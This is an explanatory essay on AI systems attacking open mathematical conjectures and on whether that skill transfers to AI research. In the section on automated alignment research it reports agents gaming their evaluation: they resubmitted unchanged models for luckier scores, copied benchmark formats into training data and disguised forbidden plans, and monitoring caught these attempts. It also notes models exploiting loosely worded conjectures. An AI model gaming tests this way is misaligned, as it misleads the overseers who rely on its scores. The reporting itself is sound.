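The proof of local smoothing clearly surpassed earlier work, which is one part of the test. Mathematicians cannot settle in six weeks whether its method will look natural with hindsight or how much else it will prove. When OpenAI released more than 700 papers on 6 October, their mathematics was better received than their presentation. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, found "some tremendous ideas" in papers that he also considered atrociously written and in some cases wrong. He added that they had made very little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

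Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted shorter proofs within days of the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This may mean that the idea had been within easy reach, as with the solutions that needed only a small hint, but a surprising proof can also be easy to digest. The cap-set proof was surprising, even though it was only a few pages long and mathematicians reworked it within weeks.

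For the Riemann hypothesis, experts can't yet say whether the method is surprising, because they don't understand it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Alpöge's outline of the argument makes no sense to specialists. One wrote that the Lean proof was the only reason to take it seriously. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

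The proof's general plan is clearer than its details. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the hard part is to construct certain families of sums over the primes and prove that they stay below a limit throughout long ranges of numbers. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above that limit, so there is none, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros to the left. This illustrates Gowers's point about existence problems, because the proof of a universal theorem depends on building the right objects.

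The proof seems to rely largely on known mathematics. On a first look, Tao thought that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In March, Tao had said that proving the hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unrelated areas. No new type of mathematics has turned up in the proof so far, but a proof this broad could well contain a new connection.

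In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, likens Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than any person could. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests instead that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The program AlphaGo played Move 37 in a 2016 game of Go, and professionals first took it for a mistake and later admired it. An AI would have to produce something like Move 37 to pass Gowers's test.

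Deep Blue is a poor comparison in one respect, because chess has fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, whereas a proof can go in any direction. Fast search alone could not have found this proof, so someone or something had to narrow the options. The proof's length doesn't show how much narrowing was needed, because millions of lines can come from many small lemmas that are each easy to find once you know you want them. The hard part is choosing which lemmas to aim for, and Alpöge may have made some of those choices. He worked with Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but that leaves open who recognized the promising directions at the beginning.

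Mathematicians have started to translate the proof into readable form. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language, none of which it proves outright, and lists what remains to be written up. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November.

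## What happens when AI is tried on conjectures nobody hand-picked?

In May 2026, a team of 21 researchers led by Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (about 2.5%), for a few hundred dollars a problem, according to Quanta Magazine.

Even at that rate, someone who tries enough problems will almost always have a success to announce. If the attempts are independent and each has a 9-in-353 chance of success, the probability of at least one solution in 100 attempts is 1 − (344/353)¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Twenty-seven attempts are enough for an even chance of at least one solution, and at $300 each they would cost about $8,000.

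Real attempts aren't independent, but this makes little difference here. If the agent always solved the same nine problems and no others, a random 100 of the 353 would include at least one of the nine about 95% of the time. Independence matters more when someone tries one problem repeatedly, because a model that lacks the necessary idea may fail 100 times for the same reason.

An agent ten times as good, solving 25% of such problems, would be practically certain to solve at least one of 100. Knowing only that there was at least one success therefore favours the better agent by a likelihood ratio of just 1 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.08. The full count is far more informative, since three successes in 100 attempts would favour the weaker agent by more than 100 million to one.

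This selection effect is weaker for the most famous problems. Erdős left few problems as well known as the unit distance problem, so nobody can attempt 100 of them. But companies still choose what to announce. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the results of 1 August as "a selection". Its cost figure of roughly $2,000 seems to be a total for all ten, although Willison took it as a limit for each. Either way, it covers only the problems that the model solved.

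### Two hundred conjectures from recent papers

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, chose their problems at random. They built a dataset, OpenConjecture, from papers posted on the preprint site arXiv since February 2026. A small language model picked out statements proposed as open conjectures, and a stronger one rejected 337 that did not qualify, leaving 1,924. The researchers then randomly drew 200 of the papers containing these conjectures and took one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures didn't dominate the sample.

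In the first pass, GPT-5.6 Sol received the whole paper and could search the web. It had to answer with a proof, a counterexample or "unresolved". Its instructions were not to assume that a conjecture was true, and to treat a claim with a gap as far worse than an honest "unresolved". The prompt contained no hints about any particular problem.

The researchers gave the conjectures that were still unresolved to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro along with the first attempt, and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro with both earlier attempts. They turned off web search for these two passes. In the first pass, the model had made a median of 18 search calls per conjecture, and some of its answers seemed more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem.

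| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs in total. A fresh copy of the model that produced each answer then reviewed it, and 84% of the answers passed, or about 105, which is just over half the sample. At the median prices, all the attempts would have cost about $400, or less than $4 for each answer that passed.

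But nobody knows how many of the 105 are correct. Jenne and colleagues looked through the reviews for obvious problems, but no expert checked the mathematics. A reviewer that is a copy of the solver may also make the same mistakes. The researchers warn readers not to treat their figures as rates of newly solved open problems.

The rate is also high partly because some conjectures in recent papers have not withstood serious attempts to solve them. The authors tried hard to solve some, but others are problems that nobody has attempted, or on which the authors expect quick progress. By contrast, most of Erdős's problems have been public for decades.

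### Were the counterexamples any good?

Jenne and colleagues had a model grade how new each counterexample was, using categories partly inspired by Gowers's list of ways to look for an example. An "off-the-shelf" counterexample is one that a specialist would try first. A "standard construction" comes from such examples by routine steps. A "nontrivial modification" requires a choice that a specialist would not find by routine search, and a "genuinely novel" object can't be reduced to known ingredients.

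About 60% of the first- and second-pass counterexamples that passed review were off the shelf, and the rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six were nontrivial modifications. None of the counterexamples received the top grade.

The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra Pro was the more inventive model. Six counterexamples are very few to judge from, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a stronger model from the effects of harder problems and a third try. The model received only conjectures that two earlier attempts had failed to settle, and those attempts had probably already refuted most of the ones with an easy counterexample. It could also read the earlier attempts, and 7 of its 11 proofs built on them.

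When a model gave up, it still typically claimed to have proved between five and eight intermediate results, and Jenne and colleagues write that its answers seemed to have almost reached a solution. But neither an attempt's length nor the number of results in it predicted success in the next pass. In one third-pass answer, the model reported that a central inequality in the second attempt was false. Gowers had a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Pro, which kept reducing his questions to narrower ones without visible progress.

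### Other trials that count their failures

In January 2026, another team led by DeepMind reported using Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The four new solutions amount to a success rate of about 0.6%, lower than the agent's 2.5% in May. But the May team used only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, so the two rates come from different sets of problems.

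In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) of Epoch AI gave several systems the same problems. His benchmark consists of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model succeeds if it proves a conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program, which the model cannot tamper with, checks that the proof is valid and proves or disproves the original statement.

AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate DeepMind agent, had earlier solved 44 of the 492. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 using little more than a command line and a text editor, with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture. The cost per solved conjecture was about $10 in both cases. The main language model inside AlphaProof Nexus was only about three months older than Claude Opus 4.8, so measured success rates, including the 9 in 353, can go out of date quickly.

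Claude Fable 5 attempted a random 100 of the conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, and solved 44. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference to the results of the models that Adamczewski tested with it. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If that continued, Claude Fable 5 would need about $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54% and $20,000 to reach 64%.

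DeepMind's researchers asked Gemini to pick 500 of 2,649 conjectures and to prefer interesting ones that were not famous and that suited automated proof. The final set is therefore not a random sample of mathematical conjectures, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of it. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so few people may ever have worked on them.

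First Proof, the project for which Blumberg helped set ten problems with unpublished solutions, has since run a second batch of ten. According to Jenne and colleagues, experts graded the answers of four AI systems, and at least seven of the problems received at least one passing answer.

In that figure, each problem had four chances to be solved. Four systems that each passed a quarter of the problems, independently of one another, would leave only about three of the ten unsolved on average. People had also already solved First Proof's problems, which is not true of an open conjecture.

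| System | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, January 2026 | 700 open Erdős problems | 4 (0.6%), plus 9 forgotten solutions |
| DeepMind's agent, May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems in formal logic | 9 (2.5%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 integer-sequence conjectures | 44 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, up to $50 each | The same 492 | 147 (30%) |
| Claude Fable 5, up to $200 each | A random 100 of the 492 | 44 (44%) |
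| Four systems in First Proof's second batch | 10 problems with unpublished solutions | At least 7, by at least one system |
| Three GPT models in turn | 200 conjectures from recent papers | About 105 (53%), as judged by the models |

In these trials, AI settled from under 1% to more than half of the open conjectures. The rate depends on the model, the budget and how strictly the answers are checked. It probably also depends heavily on how much attention the conjectures have had. The highest rate comes from the trial with the most lenient checking, where the conjectures were only months old.

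### A collection of successes

Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, presents more than 15 counterexamples that he found with GPT Pro over 12 months. Suvrit Sra, who works in the mathematics department at TU Munich, invites others to add their own and proposes three rules for admission:

1. The statement appeared in public before anyone went looking for the counterexample.
2. The counterexample refutes the original statement, with every hypothesis unchanged.
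3. Other people can verify the refutation independently, for example by exact arithmetic.

One entry answers a question that Julius Borcea and Petter Brändén asked in 2009. They considered a class of symmetric polynomials, written in a standard form, and asked whether certain coefficients can exceed fixed multiples of another coefficient. In January 2026, GPT-5 Pro proposed multiplying x₁ + 5(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) by the four expressions obtained by swapping x₁ with one of the other variables. One coefficient of the product is 7,125, which exceeds the limit of 5 × 1,281 = 6,405.

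In July, GPT-5.6 Pro answered two related questions by the same mathematicians. A list of successes can't show whether this was due to a better model or a second look, or how many other questions Sra tried. He was also well placed to choose promising targets, and at least three entries refute statements from his own papers. Larger lists have the same problem. A website that collects AI proofs and disproofs had 438 entries on 9 August and 506 on 25 August, according to Sra, but a faster-growing list may only mean that more people are trying.

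Sra's rules exclude targets that someone invented in order to refute them, altered statements and unchecked claims. But a correct counterexample can satisfy these rules even if the statement was no longer open, or if the counterexample doesn't refute what the statement's authors meant.

### Solved in 1977

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced on Bloom's website that a language model had fully resolved Erdős problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and his friend Liam Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a model had resolved without human help and that no person had already solved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

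The mathematics may have been sound, but the claim of novelty was mistaken. That mistake was easy to make because Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and nobody had collected all the problems in one place until Bloom began his list. A problem marked "open" on such a list may already have been solved, since the label means only that nobody has pointed to a solution yet. Such cases seem to be common, as Gemini found more than twice as many old solutions as new ones in its January survey.

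Barreto and Price kept trying, and by 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier solution. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer was unknown, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier. A trial that tells a model the answer is unknown could therefore understate what the model can do.

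Jenne and colleagues had the same problem with novelty even though their conjectures were new and two models had screened them. For nine of the proofs, a later paper or a revision of the original had settled the conjecture. In three of those cases, the model gave an independent argument. Some other proofs followed almost immediately from known results.

A new solution can also rely on old ideas. First Proof's referees found that several AI solutions omitted so much credit to earlier work that the referees would have called it plagiarism if a person had submitted them. Jenne and colleagues therefore asked the model for precise citations in their first pass, and the answers contained a median of two, not counting the paper that posed the conjecture. They suspect this request also led the model to put more effort into searching the literature and less into the problem.

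### The trivial group

Fidelity, which is separate from novelty, is whether the statement settled is the one its authors had in mind. For one conjecture in number theory, a model offered the trivial group as a counterexample. This group contains only the identity, so it refutes any claim that all groups of some kind contain another element. Mathematicians often exclude such cases without saying so. Another model refuted a conjecture about graphs by using a graph with one vertex and no edges, which it labelled a "literal counterexample".

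The prompts had instructed the models to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. Some answers included a paragraph on "scope", with the caveat that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and a list of changes that would rescue it. The model that reviewed the counterexamples classified a significant share of those from the first two passes as probably exploiting an imprecise statement.

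Such an answer is still useful, as a referee's would be, because an author would want to know that a hypothesis is missing. But it doesn't refute the idea behind the conjecture. In Jenne and colleagues' later passes, the models also saw only an extract from the paper, and reviews often found that the extract lacked necessary context, so the experiment itself may have caused some of the mismatches.

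Lean doesn't prevent this problem, because it checks a proof only against the statement someone has typed in. Adamczewski used conjectures about integer sequences partly because they involve only whole numbers and simple operations, which are hard to mistranslate. He still expects that some of the 492 formal statements are faulty and that faulty ones are easier to settle, which would make them more common among the solved conjectures. If 5% of the statements were faulty and Claude Opus 4.8 settled all of those, they would make up about 17% of its 147 solutions. The real share is probably lower, because people reviewed all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's solutions and found no faulty statements.

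A formal check may also cover less than the accompanying papers claim. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI claims to have disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample. One would be enough to refute the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims that there are infinitely many, which this proof does not establish.

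### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten results from August led to an open argument about fidelity. Mathematicians can turn any group into a group von Neumann algebra by treating the group's elements as matrices and including all their combinations and limits. Different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. For example, the quarter turns of a square and the symmetries of a rectangle both form groups with four elements. These groups differ because every symmetry of the rectangle undoes itself when repeated, but they produce the same algebra.

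In 1982 Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that is ICC and has property (T). Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, defines an ICC group as an infinite group in which every element h except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are elements of the form ghg⁻¹. A group has property (T) if, whenever it acts by rotations on a space, even an infinite-dimensional one, and barely moves some vector, it leaves some other nonzero vector exactly where it is.

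OpenAI's model produced an infinite family of different groups that share one algebra, together with a Lean proof. Soon afterwards, Sra noted an allegation that the model had silently used a group with an infinite centre. The centre is the set of elements that commute with every element of the group. Each of these has only one conjugate, itself, so the centre of an ICC group contains only the identity. If the allegation is right, OpenAI's groups fall outside the conjecture. On 13 September theHigherGeometer quoted the abstract of a paper that makes this case by tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code. The paper reports "two independent paths to failure" and concludes that the conjecture remains open.

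Without the ICC condition, the two groups with four elements would refute the conjecture, since every finite group has property (T). OpenAI's construction starts from a similar difference between groups. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains that one of its groups has elements that return to the identity only after four repetitions, while another has none. Much of the difficulty lies in giving both groups the same algebra despite this difference, while keeping them ICC with property (T).

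The objector has also formalised the objection in Lean, so both sides have Lean proofs. Valid Lean proofs cannot contradict each other if Lean is sound, so if both files compile, at least one must prove something other than what its author says. It might describe a different group, define ICC differently or add an assumption. Someone has to read the definitions to find out which file is wrong.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, but the available descriptions by others favour its side. Zhou, who was working on the same conjecture, describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), and Weisstein lists the conjecture as disproved by them, though neither answers the objection.

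The conjecture is false even if the objection is right, because there are other counterexamples. Zhou found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex and a system of several AI agents, and had drafted the proof by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. A manuscript on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another.

The two groups in that manuscript are simple enough to check for the alleged flaw by hand. Each element of the first group has the form (v, g), where v is a list of four integers and g is a 4 by 4 matrix from a certain family. The matrix −I, which reverses every vector, could cause the flaw because it commutes with every other matrix. But conjugating (v, −I) by a shift m gives (v + 2m, −I), which is different for every m, so (v, −I) has infinitely many conjugates and isn't in the centre. Similar short arguments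 cover the first group's other elements and the second group, whose shifts can include halves.

By 2026, specialists considered Connes's original conjecture too broad. According to Zhou, it had been natural to separate it from a narrower version, which Cyril Houdayer formulated in 2023. The narrower version concerns only lattices in certain Lie groups, the highly symmetric groups that had inspired Connes. None of these counterexamples consists of such lattices, so the narrower conjecture remains open.

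## Does skill at finding counterexamples carry over to AI research?

The dispute over Connes's conjecture should end once enough people have read the definitions in two Lean files. Disputes in AI research are seldom that easy to settle. Whether a new training method makes a model more honest depends on how researchers define honesty, which models they try the method on and how many situations they can test.

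When OpenAI announced the unit distance result, it said it expected AI to take on creative work in AI research soon. How strongly success in mathematics supports that expectation depends partly on how similar mathematics is to AI research.

| | Finding a counterexample | Improving an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed by the wording of the conjecture | "A better model" can mean many things, so researchers use benchmarks as stand-ins |
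| Checking | Minutes for an explicit object, longer for a proof | Minutes for a faster program, weeks or months for a full training run |
| Computing experiments | Optional | Usually unavoidable |
| Length | Hours or days in the best-documented AI cases | Often months |
| Choosing the question | Usually done before the search begins | A large part of the work |

Anyone can check Alpöge's map with a pencil, but finding out whether a new training recipe will produce a better model requires training one, which takes chips, electricity and time. Researchers therefore look for measurements that take few resources and predict the results of ones that take many. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool because researchers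 can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Some mathematical projects also take a long time. ChatGPT refuted Goemans's conjecture in under six hours and OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, but Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months. Long projects are also hard to use as tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

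Anthropic's essay divides model development into research and engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training. Some of the engineering closely resembles counterexample search because results can be scored quickly. For example, a kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip, such as multiplying large matrices. If its output is correct, it can be scored by its running time. Algorithms and data centre schedules can also be scored quickly. There is no such score for choosing a research direction, designing an experiment that can distinguish between two explanations, or interpreting an ambiguous result.

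### Faster kernels

AlphaEvolve is a clear case of carry-over, because the same loop that found the arrangement of 593 balls also improved Google's own engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster and cut overall training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.

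AlphaEvolve also cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. A rule it produced for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google took these measurements of its own system, but running times and idle machines are easy to measure.

People still had to set up these searches, as they do in mathematics, and the set-up can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

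Google researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap in test error between a simple probe and the best possible one. The researchers would design an environment, make a small run, and work out why the results on held-out data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve was optimising before they started a larger run. Alpöge's map needed no check on held-out data, because any map that meets the conditions is a counterexample.

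### Ten alignment failures

An alignment failure is behaviour that a model's developers don't want, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or making claims that a source doesn't support. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten such failures in small open models.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature, proposed methods and saw one another's results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved on each:

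(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

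This is guided search for a training method rather than a construction. For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large.

They also paid 28 AI safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience in the field, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

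But the agents had about 150 scored attempts per failure and could learn from each one, while the researchers contributed about four ideas per failure and couldn't revise them. If every attempt and every idea had been equally likely to come out best, the agents would still have won on all seven failures about 82% of the time. For three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, so any score above zero would have beaten them. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match, not as a direct comparison. That is still a real advantage, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

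Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need human guidance, but the starting direction may also matter little when a bad attempt wastes only half an hour. For one failure, agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach, which built on published work. Across the ten failures, wider exploration was not associated with better scores. These results resemble Gowers's description of models making many fairly standard attempts at high speed.

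Recalculating the determinant of Alpöge's map always gives −2, but a model that is tested twice can score slightly higher the second time by luck. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

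In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI improving its successor, but people had already named the ten failures and built the audit.

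### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

Someone has to decide that a new kind of failure is worth studying before anyone can measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related kind of judgement by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, using only scores that the researchers were strongly confident in. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

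Baig and colleagues calculated the 77% figure by randomly picking a score for each proposal from one of the researchers in the other discussion pair, then counting how often the preferred proposal got the higher score. The figure is therefore not any one person's score. A more usual method, which compares only proposal pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

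The models' scores are also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Guessing by coin toss would match or beat Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, and because Fable 5 was the best of many models, luck may explain part of its lead over chance. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance.

This is the most direct evidence that the skill does not carry over, because some of the same models had done well in mathematics. Fable 5 had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, and GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed answers to many of the conjectures in Jenne and colleagues' trial.

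TASTE measures agreement with experts, however, and nobody carried out the proposals to see whether the experts were right. Some of the models' difficulty may also be correctable. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it. Fable 5 reached 69% agreement on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions.

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) tests whether models can come up with good research rather than recognise it. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals for the benchmark in four areas of AI research, including code generation and automated research. It measures how closely a model's proposals, taken together, match the work of human researchers in the same area, and all the models fell well short.

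The models were better at finding the directions that researchers were working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. They gave their lowest ratings to AI ideas with no human counterpart. This makes it less likely that the models were finding good directions that people had overlooked, which a benchmark that rewards similarity to human work could penalise.

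Anthropic has reported better results for smaller decisions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step takes less foresight than choosing a project, because someone has already set the goal and earlier results can guide the choice.

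### How much AI research does AI already do?

Companies' records of their own work could provide more direct evidence than either mathematics or benchmarks. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

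Even if the figure is accurate, it matters which 26% of the work Claude led. If Claude mostly led work that could be scored quickly, its share could rise much further without any improvement in its research judgement. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how people and Claude divide work. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people typically made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. But those sessions involved people in many occupations, and most took place before Claude's share of Anthropic's research had grown so much.

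In May, METR (2026), an outside group, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

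METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

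A speed-up of this size doesn't require machines with good research judgement. Suppose coding takes half of a team's time and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the team could spend all its time on the other work, which would limit it to finishing twice as many projects. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR makes this point about Anthropic's figures. Similarly, the rest of Gemini's training limited what a faster kernel could save. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

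Epoch AI, whose staff study AI, tested six models on tasks from their own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the organisation's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

### The argument from general reasoning

OpenAI's case for carry-over has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model that refuted the unit distance conjecture was not built for mathematics.
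2. Its success therefore came from general abilities, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant fields.
3. AI research needs the same abilities.
4. So success at refuting famous conjectures is evidence that models can do AI research.

OpenAI says the model was not built specifically for mathematics, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But this is weak evidence that the model's abilities are general, because a general-purpose model can still have had much more practice at mathematics than at most other things. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies had deliberately targeted both areas, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning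 tasks, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

The claim that AI research needs some of the same abilities as mathematics is easier to defend. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment read papers, combined ideas and wrote working code, and Claude Opus 4.8 was not built specifically for alignment research. But AI research also needs other abilities. The results from TASTE and *IdeaTaste* suggest that a model can be very good at mathematics but poor at judging or planning research.

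### The argument from checkable answers

The opposing argument also starts from a fact about mathematics:

1. In mathematics, people or programs can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. Models do well in mathematics because of this.
3. The most important decisions in AI research have no such check.
4. So success in mathematics is little evidence about those decisions.

In its announcement, OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed for reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs.

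Checking can help a model both during a search and during training. During a search, it lets the program discard bad candidates, which is how AlphaEvolve works. The unit distance proof did not depend on this, since nobody corrected the model between the prompt and its answer. During training, checking lets a company reward correct answers. That may well have helped OpenAI's model, but an ability learned on checkable problems may still be useful on others. This has to be tested, and the results so far are poor for judging research proposals.

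The premise about AI research is true of some decisions now but may not stay true. Anyone can test a proposal by carrying it out, although this may take months. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs the experiment. The results of past experiments would serve as the right answers, making research judgement more like a problem with a score. They also expect some alignment failures to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so researchers will need many long runs to observe them. An agent could then no longer test hundreds of ideas in two days, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

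## How far should these results move forecasts of automated AI research?

Forecasters were underestimating AI's progress in mathematics years before the unit distance conjecture was disproved. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) looks back at predictions that Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 of AI scores on MATH, a collection of mathematical problems. Scores rose much faster than predicted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found that experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, while superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, had given it 2.3%.

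Few people expected AI to solve famous open problems so soon. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

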